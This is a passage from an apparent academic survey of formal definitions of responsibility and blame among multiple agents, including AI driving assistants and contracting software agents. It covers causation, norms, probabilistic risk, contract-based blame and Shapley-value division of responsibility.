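Neither definition suits both examples. Requiring the safest option gives a sensible answer for the treatments, but it makes every moving car responsible for not parking. Forbidding only an increase in risk lets the car drive normally, but also lets the health-care agent prescribe A when C is available. We want different rules because we expect a health-care agent to do its best for the patient but allow drivers to impose small risks on others to get somewhere, and the probabilities do not explain this difference.

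One compromise is to tolerate some risk above the lowest possible level. With a tolerance of 0.002 percentage points, the car could keep its speed but not accelerate. Someone would still have to choose the tolerance, and a value suitable for traffic would be far too strict for medicine.

The rule against raising the risk also depends heavily on the starting point. Once the car has accelerated, its higher risk becomes the new baseline. The car is responsible for accelerating, but it can then hold the higher speed without raising the risk again. A definition that compared each step with lawful driving would avoid this problem, but it would need a norm to define lawful driving.

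The requirement to control the risk whatever the other agents do can spread responsibility too widely. Suppose two cars share a road and either can raise the risk by accelerating. If only one accelerates, it is not responsible on its own for raising the risk, because it could not have stopped the other from accelerating. Only the two cars together could have guaranteed that the risk would not rise, so they are jointly responsible, even though one of them drove normally.

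The knowledge requirement is stricter than Naumov and Tao's, which pools what the members know. Gladyshev and colleagues consider pooled knowledge too weak a basis for blame, so they would not hold the two nurses who each know half of the safe's code responsible for leaving it shut. They also reject common knowledge as too demanding, since it requires that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

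Their logic allows only a finite set of probabilities, which is often sufficient because people tend to assess risks in categories such as low, medium and high. This restriction lets a formula compare the risk at two different times by going through each possible value. A computer can check the definitions in time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. Strong passive responsibility, which ignores probabilities, could not distinguish treatment A from treatment C.

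### What the alternative would have cost

The car should not have to park because parking defeats the purpose of the journey. One can include this reason in the definition by giving each action a cost. Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner did this in 2018, and Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, restate their definition in a slightly simpler form. To compare an agent's action with one alternative, calculate

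d × (N − e) / N

where:

- d is how much less likely the outcome would have been under the alternative, according to the agent's beliefs, or zero if it would have been no less likely
- e is the extra cost of the alternative, or zero if it would have cost no more
- N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, which determines how much costs matter.

The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest result for any alternative.

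Suppose the health-care agent prescribes treatment A and N is 100. Treatment B costs the same as A, while C costs 60 more. For C, d is 0.45, so the result is 0.45 × 40/100, or 0.18. For B, d is 0.25 and there is no extra cost, so the result is 0.25. The agent's blameworthiness is therefore 0.25, for not prescribing B, although C would have been safer.

Costs include effort, time, emotional strain and bad consequences such as the agent's own death. If someone could have saved a stranger only by dying, we would not blame them for not doing so. If d is 1 and the extra cost is 100, the degree of blameworthiness is about 0.01 when N is 101 and 0.99 when N is 10,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the right balance depends on the situation. In effect, N is a norm about how much people must sacrifice to prevent harm.

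As with Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, the beliefs can be the agent's own or those the agent ought to have had. Friedenberg and Halpern use the latter to blame a drunk driver who sincerely believes it is safe to drive. The costs can also be the agent's own or those society recognises. If only the agent's own costs count, a driver who cannot bear to be late has a good excuse for speeding.

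This approach also helps with the driving assistant that could have prevented the crash by braking whenever there was no signal. If constant braking has serious enough drawbacks, the assistant gets little blame for not doing it.

However, the formula has no term for how bad the outcome is. A car that accelerates raises the chance of an accident by at most 0.005 percentage points compared with any alternative, so its blameworthiness is at most 0.00005. The result would be the same if the accident could only scratch a door. Someone who wants to condemn drivers for taking small risks with other people's lives has to add the severity of the harm to the formula or adopt a separate rule against speeding.

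### Prescribed moves in traffic

Comparing what a driver did with "doing nothing" makes little sense in traffic, because even standing still affects others. In *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues instead compare it with a move that a norm prescribes. The prescribed moves must be consistent, so that nobody collides if everyone follows them.

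Their measure concerns how much room one agent leaves another. Count the moves that agent j can make without a collision, given what the others are doing. Then count the moves j would have had if agent i had made its prescribed move. Agent i's score for its effect on j is

(moves j would have had − moves j has) / moves j would have had

with a tiny number added to the denominator in case it is zero. Scores range from −1 to 1. A positive score means that i left j less room than the norm would have, which George and colleagues call assertive. A negative score means that i left more room and was courteous. If i leaves j no safe move at all, the score is 1 and i has full responsibility for j's situation.

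In one of their simulations, two cars are in the same lane of a grid, one behind the other. Each can stay where it is or move up to four cells forwards or backwards. Both move one cell forward, which leaves each of them five safe moves. The scores depend on what the norm prescribes:

| Prescribed move for both cars | Safe moves the front car would have had | Rear car's score | Safe moves the rear car would have had | Front car's score |
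|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | 6 | 0.17 | 4 | −0.25 |
| one cell forward | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| two cells forward | 4 | −0.25 | 6 | 0.17 |

The same behaviour by the two cars is judged differently depending on the norm. If cars should stay put, the rear car is crowding the front car by moving forward. If they should move two cells, the rear car is holding back for the front car, which is in its way.

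An agent that makes its prescribed move always scores zero for its effect on others. This protects people who follow the rules, but it can go too far. A driver who keeps to the prescribed speed as another car swerves into their path scores zero, even if they saw it coming and could easily have braked. To avoid this, the prescribed move would have to change as soon as the other car swerved, and George and colleagues acknowledge that such moves are hard to define for every situation. They add that prescribed moves should suit people's habits, so it would be a mistake, for example, to prescribe driving straight through a junction where people have learned to stop.

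The measure also considers only one moment and assumes that everyone has perfect information. It cannot show that a driver's own earlier mistake put them in a difficult situation.

### Norms that change what counts as the cause

Norms also influence what people call a cause, even when everyone agrees about what happened. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a 2008 experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser. Participants read about a receptionist in a philosophy department who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take pens, despite the receptionist's repeated reminders. One morning, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to take an important message but has no pens left.

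Each participant then rated their agreement with either "Professor Smith caused the problem" or "The administrative assistant caused the problem" on a scale from −3 to 3, so nobody had to choose between the two people. The average rating was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant.

Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment in 2010 with a scale from 1 to 7. They also tested a version in which the professor had permission to take a pen.

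| Version | Scale | Professor | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| original experiment | −3 to 3 | 2.2 | −1.2 |
| repeat | 1 to 7 | 4.05 | 2.51 |
| repeat, professor has permission | 1 to 7 | 3.0 | 3.53 |

The difference between the two people was smaller in the repeat, though still statistically significant. Participants' average rating of whether the professor caused the problem was also close to 4, the neutral midpoint of the scale. So the experiments support the claim that breaking a rule makes a person seem more of a cause, but they do not show that people confidently regard the rule-breaker as the cause.

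Giving the professor permission also raised the assistant's rating by about one point, although the assistant had done nothing different. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that judgements of causation are partly comparative, so the assistant seems less of a cause when there is a more obvious candidate.

### Graded causation

The but-for test cannot explain these results, because in the model the problem occurs only if both people take a pen, so each act is a but-for cause. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore rank situations by how normal they are, as they did for the unwatered flowers. "Normal" can mean statistically common, or in line with morality, the law, an organisation's policy or the way a machine is supposed to work. Some situations may not be comparable in normality.

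A witness for a cause is a situation in which the act is different and the outcome does not occur. As before, a witness counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. The normality ranking also grades the remaining causes, with one cause ranked as better than another if its most normal witness is more normal than the other's.

The witness for the professor is a situation in which only the assistant takes a pen, and the witness for the assistant is one in which only the professor does. The first situation is more normal because of the department's policy, so the professor is the better cause. If both have permission, the two witnesses should be closer in normality, and people should rate the professor and the assistant more similarly as causes.

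Halpern and Hitchcock use the example only to compare the two causes, but their requirement that a witness be normal enough could rule out the assistant as a cause altogether. In the story, assistants typically take pens. If it is therefore less normal for the assistant to leave a pen than to take one, the witness for the assistant is less normal than what actually happened, and the assistant is not a cause. This is strange, because the receptionist would have had a pen if the assistant had not taken one.

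The different meanings of "normal" can also conflict. Jonathan Livengood raised the case of a neighbour who has agreed to water a homeowner's flowers but is known to be unreliable. Watering the flowers would be normal by the standard of the promise but surprising given the neighbour's usual behaviour. If usual behaviour counts, people could escape responsibility by getting a reputation for negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that the neighbour would be just as much to blame morally, but that people would see the neighbour as less of a cause and hold the homeowner partly responsible for relying on them.

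Many philosophers object to making causation depend on norms. John Stuart Mill argued that the real cause is the whole set of conditions that produced an effect, and that we have no right to single one out. David Lewis called such selection "invidious discrimination". On this view, the professor and the assistant are equally causes, and we mention one rather than the other only because it is more useful or polite.

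Halpern and Hitchcock reply that only the equations need to be objective. They think that judging which event caused an outcome is a separate activity, which people do afterwards, often to decide who is responsible. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that the purpose of these judgments is to find a good place to intervene. In the pen example, the obvious remedy is for professors to follow the policy, which explains why people pick out the professor as the cause.

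This defence explains everyday speech well, but it is less convincing as a basis for defining responsibility, because the same norm might count twice. If the policy makes the professor more of a cause, and a definition adds further responsibility for breaking the policy, one breach increases the professor's responsibility in two ways. Definitions that use all three components need to avoid this double counting.

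### When the norm is not to cause harm

The pen example works because we can tell who broke the policy without knowing who caused the problem. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that we could not do this if the policy were simply "don't cause problems". To tell who broke that policy, we would need to know who caused the problem. But to know who caused it, we would need to know whose behaviour was less normal, which depends on who broke the policy.

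Assuming an answer and checking whether it fits does not help. If we assume that the professor broke the policy, then it would have been more normal for the professor to leave the pen. That makes the professor the better cause, which confirms the assumption. The same reasoning would confirm that the assistant broke the policy if we had assumed that instead.

We could avoid the circularity by applying the policy with a simpler definition of cause that ignores norms, such as the but-for test. Both people would then have broken the policy, since each was necessary for the problem to occur. The policy would therefore give no reason to rank one above the other, so it would no longer affect the causal judgement.

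This is a serious limitation, because many important duties are duties not to cause harm. To use such a duty in graded causation, one must translate it into rules about conduct, such as "stop at the sign" or "check the patient's blood pressure", that people can apply before deciding what caused the harm.

### Norms that assign duties

A definition can also make an agent responsible simply for failing to do its duty. *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2023) does this with a formal language for contracts between two parties. A contract consists of obligations, prohibitions and permissions, which can apply one after another or when some event occurs. It can also specify a remedy that becomes due if a party breaks a rule.

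At each step, the record shows which actions each party attempted or enabled. An action succeeds only if both parties attempt or enable it. This covers tasks that need two agents, such as lifting a heavy package, but also tasks that one agent performs while the other stays out of the way. Suppose a norm applies to robot 0, which works with robot 1:

| Norm | When the robots violate it | Who is to blame |
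|---|---|---|
| robot 0 must do the action | one or both do not attempt it | robot 0 if it did not attempt the action, otherwise robot 1 |
| robot 0 must not do the action | both attempt it | robot 0 |
| robot 0 may do the action | robot 0 attempts it and robot 1 does not | robot 1 |

If neither robot attempts an obligatory action, only robot 0 is to blame, because robot 1 has no duty to help with something robot 0 is not trying to do.

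In the paper's example, two robots have to lift incoming packages and put them on shelves. If a lift fails, the contract requires a second attempt. Robot 0 detects a package and tries to lift it twice, but robot 1 does not help either time, so robot 1 is to blame. If robot 0 had not made the second attempt, it would have been to blame, even though robot 1 had refused to help the first time.

Kharraz and colleagues also count the violations each robot was to blame for, including those the robots later put right. If robot 0 misses the first lift but both robots manage the second, they have fulfilled the contract, but one violation is still counted against robot 0.

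The robots can violate a contract without either being to blame. This happens if the contract contains a condition that nobody can meet, or if its rules conflict, for example by both requiring and forbidding the same action. Kharraz and colleagues note that in a contract without such defects, every violation is somebody's fault. This kind of responsibility gap therefore comes from the contract, and one can look for conflicts before the robots start work.

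Kharraz and colleagues call neglecting a required action "passive blame" and attempting a forbidden one "active blame". These terms do not correspond to passive and active responsibility, because blame here does not depend on whether the agent could have prevented the outcome or made it unavoidable. Attempting a forbidden action also does not always incur blame. If robot 0 attempts a forbidden lift and robot 1 does not join in, there is no violation and no blame. If robot 1 joins in, only robot 0 is to blame, even though the lift required robot 1's help.

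Contract-based blame is easy to determine from a complete record, because it does not require working out what would have happened otherwise. But it does not account for some good excuses. A robot that does not attempt a lift because its arm is broken is to blame in the same way as one that ignores the package. The parties could write an exception into the contract, but they would have to think of it in advance.

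The approach does distinguish the guard from the customer in the poisoning example. If the guard's contract requires them to stop anyone from serving poison, the guard is to blame for not acting. The customer has no such obligation and is not to blame.

### Two drivers at a junction

The person who breaks a rule may not be the person who could have prevented the harm. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, describe a collision at a junction between a northbound driver and an eastbound driver, both below the speed limit. The eastbound driver ignores a stop sign but could not have avoided the collision, whereas the northbound driver would very probably have avoided it by speeding.

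The northbound driver deserves more blame if blame depends only on consequences, because only that driver could have changed the outcome, but the eastbound driver deserves more if it depends on following rules. Triantafyllou and colleagues base their measures of blame on consequences but regard the two approaches as complementary.

It is odd to suppose that obeying the stop sign would not have helped, since stop signs exist to prevent such collisions. The assumption is useful, though, because it separates the breach from the harm. The verdict then depends on where traffic law enters the definition:

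| Role of traffic law | Northbound driver | Eastbound driver |
|---|---|---|
| none, and the outcome is the collision | responsible | not responsible |
| picks out the outcome, "someone ignores a stop sign" | not responsible | responsible |
| limits the alternatives to lawful ones | not responsible | not responsible |
| changes what counts as the cause of the collision | not responsible | not responsible |
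| assigns duties | not responsible | responsible for ignoring the sign |

If only lawful alternatives count, neither the northbound nor the eastbound driver could have avoided the collision. Graded causation gives the same result in a simple model that contains only the two drivers' choices and the collision. The witness for the northbound driver, meaning the alternative situation in which a different choice by that driver avoids the collision, is one where that driver speeds, which is less normal than what happened, and the eastbound driver has no witness.

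None of these definitions makes the eastbound driver responsible for the collision, even though that driver broke the law. The rule-based verdict is about a different outcome, that someone ignored a stop sign. A court could fine the driver for that without deciding who was responsible for the crash.

### Whether to keep norms out

Baier and colleagues define responsibility without norms, using only what agents did, knew and could have done. Gladyshev and colleagues describe a framework by Mu, Najib and Oren that also leaves out norms. It calculates degrees of responsibility from the probabilities of outcomes, holding the other agents' actions fixed.

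The main advantage of leaving norms out of the definition is that people who disagree about norms can still agree about the facts. Rafaela Vasquez and Uber, for example, disagree about her duties but can agree about when the car alerted her and whether she could have braked in time. Leaving norms out also avoids circularity when the duty is itself a duty not to cause harm, and prevents a single breach from counting twice.

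On the other hand, tests without norms make too many agents responsible. They cannot distinguish the guard from the customer, or a neighbour who promised to water the flowers from one who made no promise. Under these tests, an agent can also be responsible for not taking an alternative that nobody would want it to take, such as parking the car or speeding through a junction.

These definitions are also less free of norms than they seem. Whoever builds the model chooses the outcome, the agents and the options, and these choices often reflect a view about who should have done what. Leaving speeding out of the options in a model of the collision rules out the northbound driver's responsibility before anyone applies a test. A reader who sees only the result may not notice that a norm has influenced it.

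For this reason, it seems best to include norms but state them separately from the facts. Gladyshev and colleagues do something like this with a logic that can express several rules about risk, and they consider the logic more important than any particular rule. Halpern and Hitchcock likewise separate their equations from their ranking of what is normal, but their final verdict, that one person "caused" the problem, still sounds like a plain statement of fact. Norms are easier to recognise when they appear as a stated outcome, a list of acceptable alternatives or a set of duties. Two people who disagree about whether the guard's contract covered drinks can then change that duty in the model and leave everything else as it was.

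## Definitions that use all three components

Stating norms separately from the facts leaves open how a contribution, a power to prevent and a breach of duty combine into responsibility. Braham and van Hees drafted an answer in 2009 and published it in 2012, and Beckers calls it the most influential formal definition of its kind. It makes an agent morally responsible for an outcome under three conditions:

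- **Agency.** The agent chose its conduct autonomously.
- **Causal relevance.** The conduct contributed to the outcome.
- **Avoidance.** The agent had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees show how each condition can fail. Sleepwalkers are not responsible for the mess they make, because they did not choose to make it. Someone who took no part in the assassination of President Kennedy is not responsible for his death. A bank teller is not responsible for a robbery that they could not have stopped, or could have stopped only by seriously risking their life.

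The avoidance condition has a strategic component, because it depends on whether the teller could have acted differently, and a normative component, because a norm determines whether that alternative was reasonable.

### Contributing to an outcome and staying out of it

For causal relevance, Braham and van Hees use a test from legal theory called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An agent's conduct passes if it belongs to a set of actual events that was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without it. Suppose a fallen tree traps a jogger, it takes two people to lift the trunk, and three people lift it. Any two of them were enough and no one was enough alone, so under NESS all three contributed to the rescue. None of them is a but-for cause, because the other two would have lifted the trunk anyway.

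The avoidance condition takes three steps to check:

1. Find the combinations of strategies that the others might realistically follow. These are the ones that belong to some equilibrium, meaning a way of playing the game that rational players could settle on, given what they want.
2. For each of the agent's own strategies, count the combinations in which the agent would not contribute to the outcome. This count is the strategy's "avoidance potential".
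3. See whether some acceptable strategy had a higher avoidance potential than the one the agent followed. If so, the condition holds.

Suppose two snipers shoot and kill a victim, and Sniper 2 would have fired in any case. There is then only one combination to consider when judging Sniper 1. Firing has an avoidance potential of 0 because it contributes to the death. Holding fire has an avoidance potential of 1 because Sniper 2 alone would then cause the death. Sniper 1 is therefore responsible, although the victim would have died anyway. This condition is weaker than prevention with others fixed, because it requires only that an agent could have avoided contributing to the outcome, even if the agent could not have prevented it.

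The 2009 definition may be too weak. In another of Braham and van Hees's examples, Joan would like to go to a wedding with two friends. One friend prefers a concert, and the other will go to the wedding only if all three go. Joan goes to the cinema with the second friend. The three were never going to attend together, and Braham and van Hees say that Joan is responsible for missing the wedding but not for the friends' failure to attend together. Yet Joan is in the same position as Sniper 1. If she had gone alone, she would not have contributed to that failure, so the 2009 definition makes her responsible for it.

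The word "acceptable" supplies the normative component. For example, a carjacker threatens to kill a driver and takes the car for a bank robbery, in which innocent people are injured. The driver weighed the options and chose to give up the car, which is enough for agency in this account, and that choice contributed to the injuries. Refusing would have avoided this contribution, but nobody can reasonably demand that the driver risk death, so refusing is not an acceptable strategy. Similarly, driving a large car for pleasure adds the same emissions as driving it equally far to take a woman in labour to hospital, but only the person driving for pleasure could reasonably have stayed at home.

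Braham and van Hees deliberately do not specify which strategies are acceptable, leaving that to other theories. They also assume that agents know everything relevant except what other agents will do, so their definition does not directly cover a driving assistant that cannot tell whether there is an obstacle.

### Knowledge, intention and obligation

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022), in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, add knowledge and intention. "Stit" stands for "seeing to it that", and an agent sees to an outcome if its action guarantees it. The logic distinguishes six kinds of responsibility:

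| Category | Active form | Passive form |
|---|---|---|
| causal | the agent saw to the outcome | the outcome occurred and the agent did not see to its absence |
| informational | the agent knowingly saw to the outcome | the outcome occurred and the agent knowingly refrained from preventing it |
| motivational | the agent intentionally saw to the outcome | the outcome occurred and the agent intentionally refrained from preventing it |

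The normative component assigns each possible course of events a number, which is its value under some normative system. An agent ought to bring about a result if all of its best actions lead to that result. There are three kinds of obligation, because actions can be best given the facts, the agent's knowledge, or the agent's beliefs. These obligations can conflict. For example, a doctor who wrongly believes that a patient has normal blood pressure may have an obligation, given the facts, to avoid a drug and an obligation, given the doctor's beliefs, to prescribe it.

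The degree of blame for not meeting an obligation depends on the agent's state of mind. Suppose an operator ought to close a valve and leaves it open:

| Operator knew they had not closed it | Operator intended not to close it | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | lowest |
| no | yes | low |
| yes | no | middle |
| yes | yes | highest |

Praise for meeting an obligation follows the same scale, which ranks knowledge above intention. This is questionable because a doctor who tries a treatment hoping to cure a patient, without knowing it will work, gets less praise for the cure than one who knows it will work but only wants the fee.

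The passive causal form also doesn't single out agents who passively caused an outcome, because it counts every agent as passively responsible for whatever occurs. An agent can see to it that something does not happen only if it does not happen, so when an outcome occurs, no agent saw to its absence. This makes every agent passively responsible even for outcomes they had no power to prevent, such as the sunrise.

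The strategic component is instead part of the obligation. An agent ought to ensure that a victim survives only if its best actions guarantee survival. The agent can therefore be blamed for the victim's death only if it had an action that would have prevented the death whatever the others did. Sniper 1 had no such action and is not to blame for the death under this logic, although Braham and van Hees do assign this blame. Sniper 1 could still be to blame for a different outcome, such as having fired at the victim.

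### Causation and belief

Beckers requires that the agent's action caused the outcome and that the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. Beckers also requires that the agent had control over the action, but assumes that an AI system has control whenever its program runs correctly.

The condition about belief uses the probabilities that the agent assigned before acting. An agent meets it if, in the agent's view, some other action would have either

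- made the outcome less likely, or
- left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

An example with a bomb shows why the probability of the outcome comes first. The bomb has two switches and three detonators. Detonator 1 works if only switch 1 is on, detonator 2 if only switch 2 is on, and detonator 3 whenever switch 1 is on. Assassin 2 thinks there is a 60% chance that Assassin 1 will turn on switch 1. By turning on switch 2, Assassin 2 raises the probability of an explosion from 60% to 100%. But this lowers the probability that Assassin 2's choice causes the explosion from 60% to 40%, because leaving switch 2 off would enable detonator 1 if switch 1 were on. In fact, switch 1 stays off and switch 2 sets off the bomb. Braham and van Hees's condition excuses Assassin 2 because Assassin 2 minimised the chance of contributing, while Beckers's condition does not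 excuse Assassin 2.

The alternative condition, about causing the outcome, covers cases such as a firing squad in which each member is certain that the others will fire. No member can make the death less likely, but each can avoid being a cause of it.

Beckers also changes the causal component. Suppose two assassins target the same victim, and the second assassin's bullet hits only if the first assassin's does not. If the first assassin holds fire, the second kills the victim. Under a NESS test that follows chains of causes, holding fire is a cause of the death because it let the second bullet hit. Beckers adds that the agent must have had an alternative that would not have caused the outcome along the same causal path or part of it. Firing would have caused the death along part of that path, so holding fire is not a cause.

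Halpern's 2015 definition also avoids that result, but Beckers rejects it because of a variant of the example. In the variant, A loads B's gun but C shoots the prisoner. If C shoots only because B does not, the 2015 definition counts loading B's gun as part of a cause of the death, although nobody fired that gun.

Beckers's definition has no normative component. It leaves out duties that come with a role, such as a ship captain's, as well as intentions, the downsides of the alternatives, and whether the outcome was good or bad. Beckers leaves these to later definitions of blame and praise, which presuppose responsibility. Without a norm, however, the definition makes the driving assistant responsible for a crash if the assistant assigned any probability to an undetected obstacle, because braking would have made the crash less likely.

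### Applying the tests in stages

Datta and colleagues distinguish breaking a protocol from causing harm, as with the pilot in *Flight*. Their formal procedure starts with the causes of the harm rather than with deviations from the protocol.

Their main example is a login system. A user receives a server's public key, checks it with three notaries, and accepts it if at least two of them confirm it. An attacker substitutes another key, all three notaries falsely confirm it, and the attacker obtains the user's password and gets into the account. The analysis goes as follows:

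1. Find a minimal initial part of the record that was enough for the break-in.
2. Drop the actions whose content made no difference. Two false confirmations were enough, so there are three alternative causes, each consisting of the attacker, the user, the server and two of the notaries.
3. Remove any program that followed its protocol, such as the user's.
4. Remove harmless deviants, meaning programs that broke the protocol but contributed only through actions it prescribed. The server exchanged extra messages with another user, but these played no part in the break-in.

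Each of the three causes then consists of the attacker and two notaries. Datta and colleagues add that an accurate account of blame would also have to consider intention, knowledge and foreseeability.

Earlier the same year, *Programs as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) used the norms in its first step, which checks that the violation would disappear if every program followed its norm. Without this check, one might blame agents for departing from a protocol that would have failed anyway.

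In November 2026, *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* proposed starting with the obligation when investigating software agents that work for different firms, such as a buyer, a supplier and a carrier. The investigator first finds the version of the contract that was in force and the obligation in question. The investigator then replays the recorded events from a checkpoint, removing or replacing some of them to see whether the outcome changes. This may require removing several faults at once, which someone who looks only at the last entry in the log would miss. Finally, the investigator applies the contract's rules about excuses, transfers of risk and remedies, and only at this stage considers what the carrier could still have done.

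### The failed detector, with duties

Suppose the detector in the car has a duty to signal obstacles, the assistant has a duty to brake when it gets a signal and only then, and the driver has a duty to watch the road and brake for obstacles. As before, the detector fails, the driver is distracted and the car crashes.

| Agent | Contributed to the crash | Could have prevented it | Breached its duty |
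|---|---|---|---|
| detector | yes | only with the others fixed | yes |
| assistant | yes | yes, whatever the others did | no |
| driver | yes | yes, whatever the others did | yes |

The driver meets all three tests. The detector meets them all only if the strategic component means being able to prevent the outcome with the other agents held fixed, and only if the detector could have sent a signal. If it was broken, it could not, and the relevant duty belongs to whoever should have tested it.

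The assistant could have prevented the crash only by using the strategy "always brake". There are two ways a norm could mean that it is not responsible. If the norm is a list of duties, the assistant is not responsible because it breached none of them. If the norm limits which strategies are acceptable, "always brake" is excluded as unreasonable, and the assistant had no other strategy that could have prevented the crash.

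These two kinds of norm can lead to different conclusions about responsibility. Suppose the assistant could have avoided the crash by slowing down in fog, where the detector often fails, but no rule required it to. The assistant is then cleared under a list of duties, but not under a limit on acceptable strategies, because slowing down in fog is reasonable.

### Whether each component is necessary

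If a definition requires an agent to have actively contributed to the outcome, the guard who failed to stop the poisoning is not responsible, despite having a duty to stop it. This is a reason either to drop the causal component or to count omissions as causes.

Braham and van Hees count omissions as possible causes, because not acting is a strategy like any other. Everyone who could have watered a plant is then a cause of its death, even the Queen of England. They exclude her by leaving her out of the game, and acknowledge that such choices depend on prior moral expectations. A model that explicitly states who has a duty to water the plant doesn't need to leave her out, because it can include her without giving her that duty.

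If omissions count as causes, however, the conduct of any individual who could have prevented the outcome is a but-for cause of it. The causal component therefore matters only if the definition requires less than the ability to prevent the outcome.

Responsibility should not require that an agent could have prevented the outcome alone. When the two companies pollute the river and either one's waste is enough to kill the fish, neither could have saved them alone, so this requirement would excuse both, even if both broke the law. Under Braham and van Hees's condition, each company is responsible if it could reasonably have kept its waste out of the river, because it would then not have contributed. Responsibility still seems to require that the agent had some alternative, or the bank teller would have no excuse.

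Harm can also occur without anyone breaking a rule. In the "tragedy of the commons", herders share a pasture, each gains by grazing more cattle whatever the others do, and together they ruin the land. If no rule limits grazing, nobody is responsible under a definition that requires a breach. Under Braham and van Hees's definition, a herder is responsible if they contributed and had an acceptable way to avoid contributing. Keeping all the cattle at home is not acceptable if the herder's family would starve, but keeping some at home may be.

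Requiring a breach would also rule out responsibility for good outcomes. The three people who freed the jogger deserve credit for the rescue, although they broke no rule. Responsibility therefore requires some standard for acceptable alternatives, but not a breach. Without such a standard, the assistant would be responsible for failing to brake constantly.

### Ignorance, coercion and intention

An agent who contributed to harm, could have prevented it and breached a duty may still have a good excuse. Suppose a pharmacy mislabels a bottle and a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, harming the patient. The nurse could have prevented the harm by giving nothing, and breached a duty to give the prescribed drug, but had no reason to doubt the label.

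The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* separates knowledge from control and describes several possible knowledge requirements. Blameworthy agents might have to be aware that their conduct is wrong all things considered, or only believe that it has the features that make it wrong, or only be capable of noticing those features. Only the last requirement can cover careless people who never considered the danger. Beckers uses the agent's own probabilities, which would excuse Friedenberg and Halpern's drunk driver if the driver believed that driving drunk posed no extra risk.

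How a definition handles coercion depends on the kind of norm it uses. If the law forbids helping a robber, the driver who gave up the car to the carjacker breached a duty. Under a definition that uses a list of duties, the driver is excused only if the list includes an exception for threats. A definition that limits which strategies are acceptable needs no such exception. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that criminal responsibility requires a voluntary act that the accused had a "reasonable opportunity to avoid".

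People can be responsible for harm they did not intend, as the distracted driver is, so it seems better to let intention affect the degree of blame than to make it a condition of responsibility. A waiter who serves a poisoned drink in order to kill deserves far more blame than one who knows that something is wrong with the drink and serves it out of laziness, even though both contributed to the harm, had the same alternatives and breached the same duty.

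### Requiring, staging or weighing

A definition can require every test, use one test to decide which agents face the next, or give each test a weight. For the car with the failed detector, these approaches could give the following results:

| Approach | Detector | Assistant | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| require contribution, guaranteed prevention and breach | not responsible | not responsible | responsible |
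| find those who contributed, then those among them who breached a duty | responsible | not responsible | responsible |
| give equal weight to contribution, guaranteed prevention and breach | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Requiring every test protects agents from unfair blame, but here it excuses the one component that failed.

The staged approach gives a different result only because it leaves out guaranteed prevention. If the tests are the same and each applies to every agent in the same way, applying them in stages, in any order, gives the same result as requiring them all. But the order matters if one stage determines what the next is about. Suppose goods were due on the 10th, the carrier proposed the 14th after a road closure, and the goods arrived on the 12th. If every firm whose agreement was needed accepted the new date, there is no delay to explain. Otherwise the delivery was two days late, and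 the investigator can look for the cause.

In *Five Steps to Responsibility*, Lisanyuk (2013) distinguishes the same two routes. One starts with causal relations and then evaluates them, while the other starts with obligations between agents and then adds their actions. Lisanyuk holds that the two routes lead to different concepts of responsibility. Starting with the obligation makes sense for a contract, because the contract defines what counts as a failure. When someone has died, one can look for causes before knowing who had a duty to prevent the death.

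Weighting the tests allows a high score on one to make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, the failed detector and the blameless assistant are equally responsible. The pilot would also be partly responsible for the plane's dive, just for breaking the rules.

Beckers avoids this by using weights only for agents who already meet the definition. Everyone else has a degree of 0. The degree of responsibility is

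(reduction in the probability of the outcome) + α × (reduction in the probability of causing it)

where both reductions compare the agent's action with the best alternative, by the agent's own estimates, and α sets the importance of causing the outcome. The second term counts as zero if it would be negative.

Suppose two assassins shoot a victim simultaneously, and either shot would have been enough to kill. One assassin is known to be reliable and the other rarely shoots. The reliable assassin thought there was a 10% chance that the other would shoot, so holding fire would have reduced the probability of death from 100% to 10%. The hesitant assassin thought there was a 90% chance that the other would shoot, so holding fire would have reduced it from 100% to 90%. By holding fire, each could also have reduced their own probability of causing the death from 100% to zero. If α is 0.5, their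 degrees of responsibility are 1.4 and 0.6. If α is 10, they are 10.9 and 10.1, which makes the assassins almost equally responsible. Beckers does not say what α should be.

It seems best to decide who is responsible in stages, and to use knowledge and intention to decide how much blame they deserve. An agent would be responsible only if it contributed, by an act or an omission, and had an acceptable way not to contribute, given what it knew or should have known. This would hold both polluters responsible and clear the driving assistant. It would excuse a customer who did not know that a drink was poisoned, but not one who knew, even if that customer had no duty to guard the drinks, because knocking over a glass takes little effort.

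## Dividing responsibility among many agents

Knowing who is responsible for an outcome leaves open how much responsibility each agent bears. If two companies poisoned a river, for example, a court has to decide how much each should pay. Dividing responsibility is harder when only a coalition could have prevented the outcome, because the members' shares have to be based on a power they had only as a group.

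### The Shapley value

Most of the formal work uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. Give a coalition the value 1 if it is responsible or contains a responsible coalition, and 0 otherwise. An agent's share is the sum, over every coalition C that does not include the agent, of

|C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! × (value of C with the agent − value of C)

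where n is the number of agents and |C| is the number of members of C.

If the agents enter an empty room one at a time in random order, the fraction in the formula is the probability that a given agent finds exactly the members of C there when it enters. That agent's share is therefore the probability that its arrival turns a group that could not have prevented the outcome into one that could.

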